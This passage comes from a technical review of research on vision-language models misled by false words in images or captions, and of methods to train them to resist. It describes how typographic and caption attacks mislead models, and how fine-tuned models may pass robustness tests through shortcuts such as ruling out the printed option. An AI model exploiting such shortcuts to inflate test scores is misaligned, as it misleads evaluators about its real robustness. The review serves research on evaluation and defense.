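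The test comparing fixed and adaptive penalties also changed the size of the penalties. The fixed penalties were 1.5 for answering when both sources were wrong and 0.5 for needless abstention. The adaptive penalties changed only 64 times over 256 updates. If the adaptive penalty for answering when both sources were wrong started at zero, and the model answered half of those items throughout, its weight would reach only about 0.5. The fixed version may therefore have done worse because its penalties were too large, rather than because they didn't adapt.

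On Modality-Bias, a separate benchmark, the model trained with CARGO-VL followed only the image on 29.2% of items and only the text on 32.4%. These nearly equal rates don't show that the model chose the right source, just as an image-over-text gap of zero doesn't. A version trained with fixed penalties abstained on 42.0% of items, compared with 1.1% for the full method, which also suggests that the fixed penalties were too harsh.

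### Rewarding the right part of the picture

CARGO-VL uses the model's answer to infer which source it followed. *DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model draw boxes around the parts of the picture it relies on, then give its reasoning and its answer. Each training question comes with three versions of the picture. The first is the original. The second masks the evidence, so the right response is "unknown". The third masks irrelevant regions and leaves the right answer unchanged, which keeps the model from treating every mask as a reason to abstain.

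The reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{region}}.$$

When the evidence is visible, $R_{\text{answer}}$ rewards a correct answer and penalizes "unknown". When the evidence is hidden, it rewards "unknown" and penalizes any guess, and it penalizes correct guesses more because the model must have got the answer from somewhere other than the evidence. $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards output in the required form. $R_{\text{region}}$ rises with the overlap between the model's boxes and the evidence, falls with their overlap with irrelevant regions, and is zero when the evidence is hidden.

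Xu and colleagues built a dataset of about 100,000 images without manual labels. Qwen2.5-VL named the things that each question depended on, and an object detector and a text-recognition program located them. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using GRPO with groups of four answers. These are accuracies in per cent on everyday photographs (VQAv2), spatial relations (VSR), documents (DocVQA) and text in photographs (TextVQA):

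| Training | VQAv2 | VSR | DocVQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 63.6 | 92.0 | 79.1 |
| SFT on original pictures | 61.2 | 54.5 | 51.9 | 56.0 |
| SFT on all three versions | 66.5 | 53.7 | 84.3 | 73.0 |
| GRPO with answer and format rewards | 70.4 | 58.4 | 85.4 | 72.8 |
| GRPO with the full reward | 72.1 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 82.9 |

The full method improved both object recognition and reading. Compared with the original model, it gained 2.0 points on DocVQA and 3.8 on TextVQA, though some of that gain may come from practice on similar questions. SFT on the original pictures is a suspiciously weak baseline. It lowered the DocVQA score by 40 points even though the training data included DocVQA questions, so the new output format or a poor training setup may have caused the drop.

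The last two rows also differ in more than one way. The weaker GRPO run lacked both the region reward and the answer reward's special terms for hidden evidence, so it is unclear which addition produced the 8.6-point gain on DocVQA.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model abstained when they hid hand-marked evidence. It abstained 64.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% and 33.1% for two earlier methods.

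DeFacto removes evidence but never adds text that contradicts it, so its results don't measure how well the model would resist a false label. A developer could adapt it by masking the monitor, leaving "Remote Control" readable, and rewarding the answer "unknown". The region reward could also favour boxes around the monitor for questions about the object and around the writing for questions about the text.

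Anyone making such an adaptation would need to choose the evidence carefully. In DeFacto's pipeline, Qwen2.5-VL identifies the relevant objects from the picture, and a false label could mislead it into naming a remote control. The mask also has to hide enough of the surrounding clues. If a keyboard and mouse remain beside the masked screen, "computer monitor" is a reasonable inference, but the reward would penalize that answer more heavily than a wrong guess.

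### Matched pairs without sampling

Matched versions can also go into an ordinary training loss, which avoids sampling answers and running a judge. Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding on Request*, train models to follow whichever source the user asks for. In their example, an image shows a purple frog, the caption calls it green, and the user wants the answer from the image. An edit then turns the frog orange. Let $m(y \mid C)$ be the log-probability of answer $y$ in context $C$, with $v$ and $v'$ for the old and new answers and $C'$ for the edited context. Their added loss is

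$$L_{\text{CTM}} = -\log\sigma\big(\gamma[m(v \mid C) - m(v \mid C')]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\gamma[m(v' \mid C') - m(v' \mid C)]\big).$$

The loss falls when the edit makes "purple" less likely and "orange" more likely, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly these shifts count. Suppose the log-probability of "purple" drops from −1 to −3 and that of "orange" rises from −4 to −2. Both shifts are in the right direction, but if "green", the caption's answer, has a log-probability of −1.5 after the edit, the model will still choose it. Dassen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and combine the loss with SFT, which trains the model directly on the right answer.

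The model succeeds on an item only if it is right both before and after an edit. When told to use the image, Gemma-3-4B was right on 33.6% of the items in one benchmark, but it also followed the edited image on only 15.0% of the items. Training improved control over both sources. LoRA worked best overall, although training a single new word vector for each source also gave fairly strong control over image requests.

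The paired loss helped in several settings where plain SFT was weak. Unlike the paired loss, CARGO-VL directly trains the model to keep its answer when the other source changes, by rewarding the same right answer across three versions of a question. Dassen and colleagues didn't compare the paired loss with reinforcement learning, but it takes fewer resources, so it makes sense to try it first when the possible answers are known in advance, as they are for a photograph with an added label.

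## Testing whether the model still reads documents and signs

A model that has learned to resist misleading words may have become worse at reading invoices, charts and road signs. RIO-Bench's own text questions are only a partial check, because the mixed training set draws on the same source. Waseda and colleagues therefore also tested four of their assistants on four outside benchmarks:

- AI2D has multiple-choice questions about labelled diagrams from school science.
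- ChartQA has questions about charts, some of which need arithmetic on the values.
- DocVQA has questions about scanned documents, such as letters and forms.
- InfoVQA has questions about infographics, which combine text, numbers and pictures.

The table shows scores in per cent before training, after object-only training and after mixed training.

| Model | AI2D | ChartQA | DocVQA | InfoVQA | Average |
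|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.5 / 46.3 / 51.5 | 17.9 / 12.9 / 17.7 | 23.8 / 12.2 / 27.0 | 21.7 / 15.9 / 22.4 | 29.0 / 21.8 / 29.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 57.6 / 48.9 / 55.1 | 19.1 / 8.4 / 17.5 | 27.8 / 5.1 / 24.5 | 26.2 / 13.9 / 23.6 | 32.7 / 19.1 / 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.9 / 76.4 / 81.2 | 83.0 / 67.1 / 84.6 | 94.4 / 91.1 / 94.0 | 80.2 / 75.9 / 78.9 | 85.1 / 77.6 / 84.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 46.3 / 70.1 / 67.8 | 29.7 / 52.2 / 68.8 | 81.3 / 75.7 / 89.6 | 57.0 / 59.7 / 65.4 | 53.6 / 64.5 / 72.9 |

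The Qwen2.5-VL-7B result is the most useful because the model already read text well before fine-tuning. Object-only training lowered its ChartQA score by 16 points but its DocVQA score by only 3. Mixed training left every score within 2 points of the original, even though the text questions in the mixed set are all about photographs rather than scanned pages or charts.

Mixed training did more harm to LLaVA-1.5-13B, which lost 1.6 to 3.3 points on each benchmark. Both LLaVA models are a weak test of document reading, though, because they had little of this ability to lose. Most small print is illegible at their low image resolution.

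### Why Llama seems to read better after training

Llama's average score rose after both kinds of training, even though object-only training made it worse at reading text in photographs. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can lose the ability to read text in photographs and still read documents and charts.

A simpler explanation is that Llama scored low at first because of the form of its answers. AI2D is multiple-choice, like half of the object-only training set, and training on that set raised Llama's AI2D score by 24 points even though the set contained no diagrams. With the describe-then-answer prompt, the untrained model scored 9.7% on AI2D. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model must often have given answers that the scoring program couldn't match to an option.

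DocVQA was the only score that fell after object-only training, from 81.3% to 75.7%. Llama already did well on that benchmark, so its answers were probably already in the expected format, leaving less to gain from practice with short answers. The drop may therefore reflect a real loss of reading ability, which is hidden in the average score by gains from better answer formatting.

The usual score for DocVQA and InfoVQA shows how much the form of an answer can matter. If $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn the model's answer into the reference answer, and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two, the score is

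$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - d/n & \text{if } d/n < 0.5, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the right answer is "iMac", a model that misreads it as "iMoc" scores 0.75, because one character in four is wrong. A model that answers "The name is iMac" scores 0, because removing the extra words takes 12 edits to a 16-character answer. It would be sensible to have a person or another model score the answers again for content alone. A large gap between the two scores would point to a problem with format.

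### Documents after training on false captions

Training models to resist false text accompanying an image seems to do little harm to their reading. Deng and colleagues tested their two fine-tuned models on 1,000 DocVQA questions with no added description. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 90.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 53.6% to 52.2% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

The models may have kept their ability to read because the training set was small, or because a model can learn to discount captions without changing how it treats text in a picture. The models also became more robust on documents. Averaged over correct, false and irrelevant descriptions, Qwen's DocVQA accuracy rose from 80.8% to 89.0%, and LLaVA's rose from 51.1% to 56.2%.

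### Narrow training can damage reading without any misleading words

Two studies of forgetting, neither of which used misleading text, suggest that the false labels may not be the main cause of the damage in object-only training. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained assistants on five tasks in turn and tested them after each one. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, taught assistants to solve jigsaw puzzles by working out the correct order of nine shuffled pieces of a photograph.

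Both studies included Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with almost the same starting scores as in Waseda and colleagues' experiment. These are its scores in per cent:

| Training | DocVQA | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 80 |
| Object questions with false labels | 91.1 | 75.9 |
| Mixed object and text questions | 94.0 | 78.9 |
| Bird species | 77.2 | 61.9 |
| Bird species, then counting | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| Jigsaw puzzles, SFT on bare answers | 67.1 | 44.6 |
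| Jigsaw puzzles, GRPO | 94.4 | 79.1 |

Fine-tuning a model to name birds from about 6,000 photographs harmed document reading far more than fine-tuning on 16,000 pictures with false labels. The comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues updated all the weights in the bird run, while Waseda and colleagues used LoRA. Still, a drop in reading performance after conflict training doesn't by itself show that the model has learned to discount written text.

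Much of the lost performance also came back without training on reading. After the counting task, Zhu and colleagues trained the same model on questions about medical images, and its DocVQA score rose from 30.2% to 76.1%. Its AI2D score had fallen from 82.9% to 0.1% after counting, and the medical training brought it back to 64.0%. Guessing would score far above 0.1%, so the model had probably stopped answering with option letters. Training next on TextVQA, which does involve reading, raised its DocVQA score to 90.0%.

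Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a shift in what the model tends to output. After training on the counting task, another assistant, LLaVA-OneVision, was asked to summarize a photograph of a bed and responded, "There is 1 pillows in this image." They measured the probability this assistant assigned to number words when describing ordinary pictures, at several points in training and with several tuning methods. Its average score on eight general benchmarks tended to be lower when that probability was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.84.

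The vision encoder may recover differently from the language model. When Zhu and colleagues trained only LLaVA-OneVision's language model, its DocVQA score fell to 75.9% after counting and recovered to 84.2% after the medical questions. When they trained only the encoder, the score fell to 79.6% after counting and to 75.1% after the medical questions, and recovered only after TextVQA, to 85.1%. The encoder may have stopped passing on some details of the letters until training on TextVQA restored them. But this is a single sequence of tasks, so the pattern could have another cause.

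Fine-tuning with LoRA can still weaken a model's ability to read text in images. With LoRA matrices in the feed-forward layers of LLaVA-OneVision's language model, DocVQA fell from 87.1% to 74.1% over the five tasks. Updating only the original attention weights kept it at 86.1%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this attention-only training left DocVQA at 92.7% after all five tasks, compared with 66.8% when every weight was trained, although it had fallen to 85.6% after the bird task. Nobody seems to have tried attention-only training on text–image conflicts, where the model has to change how it uses words and not just learn a new task.

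The form of the training answers also matters. In the jigsaw experiment, SFT on bare answers lowered the DocVQA score to 67.1%, but SFT on worked solutions written by GPT-4o left it at 92.1%. SFT on correct solutions that Zhang and colleagues had collected from the model during reinforcement learning left it at 93.5%. For conflict data, a team could likewise sample answers from the original model and train on the correct ones instead of on bare object names.

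### Three ways reading can fail

Suppose a fine-tuned model gets the photograph of a computer with "iMac" on it, with no misleading word added, and the user asks what name is on the computer. A wrong answer could come from any of these problems:

- The model no longer recognizes the characters. It answers "iMoc" or some other wrong word, and makes the same sort of mistake when the user asks it to copy the writing.
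- The model recognizes the characters but doesn't use them. It copies "iMac" correctly on request, but when asked for the name, it says that it can't tell or guesses a brand from the computer's shape.
- The model gives an object name in reply to a text question. It answers "computer monitor", and may do the same when asked to copy the writing.

Asking for a copy separates these problems in many cases, but not when the model names the object whatever the request. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can then make a second picture, in which the name reads "iMoc", and compute

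$$D = \log \frac{p(\text{iMac} \mid v_1, q)}{p(\text{iMoc} \mid v_1, q)} - \log \frac{p(\text{iMac} \mid v_2, q)}{p(\text{iMoc} \mid v_2, q)},$$

where $v_1$ is the original picture, $v_2$ is the altered one and $q$ is the question. A general preference for the familiar name adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels. If $D$ is near zero, the change of letter has no effect on the choice between the two names. If $D$ is about as large as it was before training, the model can still tell the words apart, even if its actual answer is "computer monitor".

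Published results don't separate these problems well. After object-only training, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the answer "computer monitor", and Waseda and colleagues write that it still detected the text but failed to interpret it. They also found that it sometimes ignored harmless text in pictures with no added words. These examples suggest that object-only training can cause more than one of the problems, but they don't show how often each occurs.

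Object-only training cut LLaVA-1.5-13B's DocVQA score by about four-fifths but its AI2D score by only 15%. This may be because the model picks from given answers on AI2D, so a habit of naming objects does less harm. AI2D may also require less reading of small text, which would produce the same pattern.

A model can also ignore the text that accompanies an image, as Deng and colleagues' model did when they trained it without text-only examples. A document benchmark with no captions wouldn't detect this, so an application that relies on captions needs a separate test with correct captions.

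### A reading test for a fine-tuned model

The four outside benchmarks are a good start, but a team should add its own pictures and run the same questions on the model before and after training. A useful set would have five parts:

| Part | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Copy a page that contains misspelled words | Lost recognition of characters |
| Charts | Read one printed value; compare two bars | Poor reading or poor reasoning |
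| Forms | Give the total on an invoice that also has a subtotal | Finding the wrong text |
| Scene signs | Give the name on a shop front | Object names in reply to text questions |
| Objects identified by a label | Say what is in a jar of white powder | Ignoring text that settles the answer |

The transcription test includes misspellings because models can guess words instead of reading them. For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) built the FaithC4 benchmark from 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They changed about 5% of the characters by scrambling the inside of words or substituting random or similar-looking characters, then rendered the pages at full legibility. The right answer is the text as printed, so a model that sees "prbolem" and writes "problem" is wrong.

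They measured the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, missing and extra words, and $N$ is the number of words on the page. On the English pages, the altered words raised the error rate by at most 0.7 points for traditional text-recognition programs, but by up to 6.9 points for general assistants. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, with a rise of at most 0.2 points.

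Only some of the extra errors restored the original spelling. When the letters were scrambled, these corrections made up about 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors on the altered words, 59% for olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialized for documents, and none for traditional programs. The altered words also caused mistakes elsewhere on the page. With scrambled words present, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words was 7.3 times as high as on the original pages.

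A fine-tuned assistant can transcribe clean pages correctly despite mild damage to character recognition, because it may fill in a blurred or misread word from context. Comparing error rates on clean and altered pages before and after training would help reveal this damage. The prompt should ask the model to copy spelling mistakes as they appear. The FaithC4 prompt asked only for all the text in the image, so some models may have treated correcting words as helpful.

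The chart questions should test reading separately from calculation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 16-point loss on ChartQA could come from misreading values, making mistakes when combining them, or answering in the wrong format. If the model still outputs two printed values correctly but can't identify the larger one, more training on reading is unlikely to help.

Forms matter because a wrong answer is often another piece of text from the same page. If the model gives an invoice's subtotal instead of its total, it has recognized the characters but picked the wrong field. The forms should come from the application itself and should include some photographed at an angle or in poor light if users will send them that way.

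The sign pictures should include genuine text that looks pasted on, such as subtitles, date stamps and price labels. A model trained on misleading overlays could learn to discount any text that looks like them but still read ordinary shop signs correctly. Asking about both the object and the text in each picture would also show whether the model's answer changes with the question.

For the labelled jar, the builder should photograph the same jar twice, once labelled "sugar" and once labelled "salt", so that the right answer depends on the label. Medicine bottles, spice tins and unmarked cartons would work the same way. The truthful-label control, by contrast, can be answered from the object's shape alone.

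This last part fills the largest gap in the published tests. Waseda and colleagues test text in photographs, diagrams, charts, documents and infographics, and Deng and colleagues test documents, but neither study tests transcribing whole pages or includes a set of objects that only a label can identify. A model that had learned to ignore writing only when asked about objects would do well on DocVQA and still answer "white powder" even when a label names the substance.

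The closest existing test is probably Deng and colleagues' website brand-recognition task, because the page often shows the company's name. When no false brand name was added to the website's code, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 89.7% before fine-tuning and 89.4% after. This result is encouraging, but asking about a brand already suggests looking for a name, unlike asking what is in a jar.

A few hundred questions per part are enough to catch large losses, provided that the team compares the two models question by question. Suppose that out of 500 questions, the model gets 20 wrong that it used to get right, and 8 right that it used to get wrong. The score falls by only 2.4 points, but

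$$z = \frac{20 - 8}{\sqrt{20 + 8}} \approx 2.3,$$

and a value beyond 2 in either direction would arise by chance only about one time in 20. If the numbers were 50 and 38, the score would fall by the same 2.4 points, but $z$ would be only 1.3, so the team would need more questions to tell whether the model had become worse at reading.

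## Testing for shortcuts and for conflicts unlike the training data

Some fine-tuned models score higher on pictures with a wrong word than on pictures without one, probably because they rule out the answer option that matches the word. Waseda and colleagues didn't test for this shortcut directly, so the only evidence for it is indirect, from patterns in their tables.

### Higher scores with a wrong word

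Part of the evidence comes from Typo-D, a test set built from existing questions about objects, colours, counts and everyday reasoning (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, 2024). Each picture has a randomly chosen wrong answer printed on it in white, always at the same size and in the same place. Waseda and colleagues tested four of their assistants on a version with two options per question. The table shows their accuracy in per cent before training, after object-only training and after mixed training.

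| Model | No added word | Wrong word added |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 / 45.6 / 86.3 | 62.2 / 43.1 / 91.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 86.9 / 78.6 / 85.8 | 48.5 / 61.0 / 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8 / 93.4 / 94.5 | 73.9 / 97.9 / 98.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 91.7 / 94.4 / 96.8 | 58.5 / 96.7 / 96.9 |

After mixed training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 94.5% on clean pictures and 98.0% on pictures with a wrong word printed on them. If the printed word is always the wrong option, as the design of Typo-D suggests, a model can get every question about these pictures right by choosing the other option.

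A rough calculation shows how much of this would be needed. Let $a$ be the accuracy on clean pictures and $e$ the share of attacked items on which the model rules out the word. If the word has no other effect,

$$\text{attacked accuracy} = e + (1-e)\,a.$$

For Qwen, $0.980 = e + (1-e) \times 0.945$ gives $e \approx 0.64$. This share could be much smaller if the model rules out the word only when it is unsure about the picture. The scores by question type fit this possibility. With a wrong word added, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 97.0% on reasoning questions, where the picture leaves the most doubt, and stayed at almost 100% on object recognition.

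RIO-Bench provides stronger evidence. Before object-only training, the hardest false labels, those closest in meaning to the true object, lowered accuracy the most, but after it all six models scored highest with those labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 98.4% with no label, 98.5% with easy labels, 98.7% with medium ones and 99.7% with hard ones. On 3,166 test pictures, it made about 51 errors without a label and about 10 with a hard one.

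A model that rules out the label would produce this reversal. If the picture shows a cat, ruling out "car" removes an option the model was unlikely to choose, but ruling out "dog" removes its most likely mistake.

Two other explanations fit the results less well. If clean pictures had become unfamiliar to the models, all three kinds of label should raise the score, but with easy labels the six models stayed within 0.5 points of their clean scores. Practice with hard labels could explain the results of mixed training, which uses only hard labels, but it is a weaker explanation for object-only training, which seems to have used all three kinds.

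Waseda and colleagues also show attention maps for the monitor with "Remote Control" written over it. Both fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the word in a middle layer and to the monitor later. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason their way past the misleading text. But a model that simply rules out the written word would also have to read it, so the maps fit either explanation.

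The models still seem to recognize the objects. Their clean scores on RIO-Bench are 95% or more, and they also improved on open-ended questions, where there are no options to rule out. Ruling out the option that matches the label may add only a point or two to their scores, but the same habit could make them reject the correct answer when the label is right.

### What truthful labels would reveal

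The truthful-label control would settle the question. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions about objects. In 80 pictures the object is clear, and in the other 20 it is hard to make out, so the model gets only 15 of those right. Its clean score is 95. These are its scores with labels added, under five different policies:

| What the model does with the label | False labels | Truthful labels |
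|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 95 | 95 |
| Rules it out when the picture is unclear | 100 | 80 |
| Always rules it out | 100 | 0 |
| Follows it when the picture is unclear | 80 | 100 |
| Always follows it | 0 | 100 |

Subtracting a model's score with false labels from its score with truthful labels shows how it uses the labels. The difference is zero if the model ignores labels, negative if it inverts them, and positive if it gives them some weight. The two inverting policies rank highest on a test with only false labels.

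Such a test also makes the fourth policy look poor, although it may be the best one in practice because most labels on real packages are true. If a share $f$ of labels is false, following labels in unclear cases scores $100 - 20f$, which beats ignoring them whenever $f$ is below 25%. Developers who expect attacks may still prefer a model that ignores labels.

Qwen's accuracy on the Typo-D control, where the printed words are truthful, could vary widely depending on how the model uses those words. If it rules out the printed word on 64% of items regardless of the picture, its accuracy would be about $0.36 \times 94.5 = 34\%$. If it does so only when uncertain, accuracy might fall by a few points. If it ignores the words, accuracy would stay at about 94.5%.

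A second control adds a word that isn't among the options, such as "banana" on a picture where the choice is between a monitor and a remote control. Ruling out "banana" doesn't narrow the choice, so a model that relies on ruling out the written word should score about the same as it does on pictures without added words. If it still scores higher, it is probably just more familiar with pictures that have added words.

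### Options that give away the answer

RIO-Bench's multiple-choice questions have another weakness, which also affects training. The true object and the hard wrong option are siblings in the class hierarchy, so a model that has learned this pattern can narrow the options cat, dog, horse and car to cat or dog without using the image. It would then score 50% by guessing instead of 25%.

In the mixed training set, "dog" is also the word written in the picture. A model that rules out "dog" and picks the most closely related option will correctly answer "cat" without recognizing the cat. This shortcut should work for nearly every multiple-choice object question in the set, except those where the program couldn't find a suitable sibling class and used another class instead.

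There is no direct evidence that any model has learned this rule, and the high clean scores show that the models can do well without it. But the rule weakens the incentive to use the picture. It also changes what share of the training labels should be truthful. One in four is enough only if the options provide no clues to the answer. If every false label is the true object's sibling, half of the labels must be truthful to keep the written word from helping a model choose between the two.

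To test for this shortcut, a builder can put each label on a plain grey picture and ask the same four-option question. A model that uses neither the label nor the pattern in the options should score about 25%, and one that follows the label should score zero. A score near 100% would mean the model has learned to combine the label with the pattern. To prevent the shortcut, the builder could choose the options first and then pick photographs so that each position in the hierarchy is the right answer equally often.

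### Fonts, colours and question templates

A generated dataset also has regularities that nobody intended as clues. These are some of the ones in RIO-Bench, with a test for each:

| Regularity in the training data | What a model could learn | Test |
|---|---|---|
| All added words are in DejaVu Sans | Discount this font | Use other fonts and handwriting |
| Misleading phrases for text questions are white with a black outline | Discount outlined white letters | Ask about a real subtitle in that style |
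| Added words never cover existing writing | Discount words that stand apart | Put the false word on a label or sign that already has text |
| False object labels are class names from Open Images | Discount bare nouns | Write "This is a remote control" or a brand name |
| Object questions follow two fixed templates | Ignore writing only after these sentences | Reword the questions |

The question templates matter most for the claim that a model has learned to use text selectively. Every object question in the training set is either "Which object is present in the image?" with four options or "What objects can be seen in the image?" with an instruction to give only object names. All other questions are about text. A model could therefore learn only to name the object when it sees either of these two questions and to read the text otherwise.

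Pairs of similar questions would expose such a rule. For the computer with "iMac" on it and "dell" added, a user might ask "What kind of thing is this?" and "What is this thing called?" The first asks for the object. The second could reasonably be asking for the name, but a builder would want a clearer version, such as "What does the maker call this computer?" The wording should vary, but a person should still be able to tell easily when a question requires reading the text.

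These tests work best when they change one thing at a time and the original model is run on the same pictures. A fine-tuned model may do worse with handwriting because the handwriting is hard to read or because the model depends on the font, and the original model's score helps distinguish the two.

While choosing the style for Typo-D, Cheng and colleagues already made versions with five letter sizes, five levels of opacity, two dozen colours and sixteen positions. Even letters 6 pixels high lowered accuracy by 11%. Running a fine-tuned model on these versions would show whether its resistance depends on how conspicuous the word is.

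### From object names to colours and counts

Typo-D is a fair test of transfer in one respect. Three of its four parts ask about something other than which object is present, so the false word may be "red" or "five", words that never appear as false object labels in RIO-Bench.

Mixed training removed 91% of LLaVA-1.5-13B's errors on RIO-Bench's attacked multiple-choice questions, but only 27% of its errors on attacked Typo-D. Accuracy on attacked object recognition rose from 44.1% to 89.6%, while accuracy on counting rose only from 40.0% to 48.2% and accuracy on colours fell from 60.0% to 57.4%. The model seems to have learned little beyond resisting false object names, which would explain the smaller improvement on Typo-D.

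With the describe-then-answer prompt and no training, the same model scored 73.3% on attacked Typo-D, compared with 62.5% after mixed training. On RIO-Bench, mixed training did much better than the prompt. A team that compared the two fixes only on data made by its own recipe would have picked the one that does worse on unfamiliar questions.

The other three models transferred much better. Mixed training removed 92% of Qwen's errors on attacked Typo-D, 93% of Llama's and 78% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's. The elimination trick could explain some of this improvement, because ruling out the printed word works as well for colours and counts as for objects. A version of Typo-D with truthful words would therefore test transfer better than the existing one.

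After object-only training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on clean Typo-D pictures fell from 94.9% to 45.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and its accuracy on object recognition fell to 28.0%. Most likely, the model often gave replies that the scoring program couldn't match to either option. Misleading words can't be the cause, since these pictures have none added. A bias towards one option letter would give about 50% if the right answers are spread evenly. A habit of rejecting the printed word can't explain the drop either, because it would help when the wrong word is present, but accuracy on object recognition was then even lower, at 12.9%.

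The mixed set prevented most of this damage, but LLaVA-1.5-7B still lost 8.6 points on clean pictures, and its counting accuracy fell from 94.7% to 75.8%. Qwen gained 7.7 points on clean pictures after the same training. Results for one model do not reliably predict results for another, even within the LLaVA family.

### New kinds of question with text beside the image

Deng and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models on documents, mathematical figures and website brands. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average over true, false and irrelevant text rose from 46.4% to 72.3% on brands, but only from 41.0% to 41.6% on maths, which looks like strong transfer in one case and almost none in the other. The separate scores, in per cent before and after training, give a different picture:

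| Questions | Model | No text | True text | False text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6 → 52.2 | 90.8 → 75.5 | 10.0 → 42.8 | 52.4 → 50.2 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5 → 90.3 | 95.1 → 93.1 | 57.5 → 84.3 | 89.9 → 89.5 |
| Maths | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.8 → 35.3 | 74.8 → 68.7 | 19.7 → 23.5 | 28.4 → 32.7 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.4 → 58.5 | 77.8 → 74.0 | 28.9 → 40.3 | 54.9 → 57.2 |
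| Brands | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.6 → 81.4 | 77.6 → 78.3 | 62.5 → 69.5 | 16.3 → 69.1 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.7 → 89.4 | 88.9 → 90.1 | 86.5 → 88.8 | 70.2 → 87.4 |

LLaVA's large gain on brands came mostly from examples with irrelevant text. Before fine-tuning, replacing the website's code with a Wikipedia passage cut the model's accuracy to 16.3%, and fine-tuning largely fixed this. Accuracy improved by only 7 points when the code contained a false brand name. The published score of 46.4% before fine-tuning also seems to be a mistake, because the three scores behind it average 52.1%.

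The false brands are a mild test. Deng and colleagues added an invented name, such as "MobrisPremier", and left the rest of the code in place, so the text in their example still mentions Adobe, the right answer. The false name would be harder to dismiss if it belonged to a real competitor or if the true brand had been removed from the code.

On maths, the summary score barely moved because LLaVA got better at handling false and irrelevant text but worse at using true text. Resistance to false text alone can be measured by the drop in accuracy when the model is given false text instead of no text. Training removed about 80% of that drop on documents and about 30% on maths for both models, and 26% on brands for LLaVA.

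Deng and colleagues attribute the weak result on maths to the questions being less like the training questions. Difficulty may also matter, because a model that answers only a third of the questions correctly from the figure has little visual evidence to weigh against a confident false statement.

The scores with true text serve the same purpose here as truthful labels do for in-image text. After training, both models still did better on documents and maths with true text than with none, so they had not learned to reject text regardless of whether it was true. They did benefit less from true text than before; for LLaVA on documents, the gain fell from 37 points to 23. Unlike RIO-Bench's set of false labels, the training mixture included matching descriptions, which may have kept the models from learning to reject all text.

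### Separating false text from text that favours a wrong answer

Some forms of false text are more harmful than others. In *When Helpful Text Hurts*, Le Thi Thanh, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) kept the picture, question and options fixed and changed only the accompanying text. In one example, the picture shows boys building a sandcastle, and the options are building castles, tunnelling, fighting and eating. The faithful text mentions a sand structure. The contradictory text describes the boys flying a kite, which is false but doesn't match any option. The redirecting text describes them wrestling and shoving, which points to "fighting" without using the word.

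On ScienceQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81.3% without text, 96.1% with faithful text, 80.3% with contradictory text and 37.3% with redirecting text. A test set with only contradictory captions, and no redirecting ones, would therefore make almost any model look robust. The redirecting texts were as long as the faithful ones, so length can't explain the gap between those two scores.

The same design could reveal whether a fine-tuned model has learned to rule out whatever answer the text supports. On A-OKVQA, which has four options per question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 85.2% of questions correctly without text. If its errors were spread evenly, it would choose each wrong option about 5% of the time. With text redirecting it to one wrong option, it chose that option 26.1% of the time. A fine-tuned model that ignores the text should choose the targeted option about 5% of the time, and one that has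 learned to rule it out should choose it less often.

Le Thi Thanh and colleagues deliberately left out fine-tuned models. They argue that fine-tuning changes a model's general ability along with its use of text, and that a model might learn to discount all accompanying text. Both are good reasons not to use fine-tuned models to measure the original bias. But the second is also a reason to run this test on them, because a model that discounts all text would gain less from faithful text.

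Their own remedy steers the model's activations without changing its weights. Averaged over six models and four datasets, it raised scores by 7.0 points with redirecting text and lowered them by 1.3 with faithful text. If an application receives only these two kinds of text, the method gives a net gain when more than about 16% of the texts are redirecting. That is close to the 15% threshold for Qwen2-VL-7B after Deng and colleagues' fine-tuning, so both steering and fine-tuning suit applications where misleading text is fairly common.

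### Handwriting, realistic signs and conversation

Waseda and colleagues tested their trained models only on misleading words that a program had added to the pictures. *SCAM* would be a natural next test because its handwritten notes often mislead a model on different photographs than digital words do.

But its questions share Typo-D's weakness, because a model can always find the right option by ruling out the word on the note. None of the untrained assistants that Westerhoff and colleagues tested did better with the handwriting than without it. If a fine-tuned model did, it might have learned this shortcut.

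Truthful labels would be easy to add in the digital version, because a program could type the object's name on the note instead of the wrong word. A handwritten version needs new photographs, but even a hundred correctly labeled notes would be enough to detect a strong tendency to reject labels.

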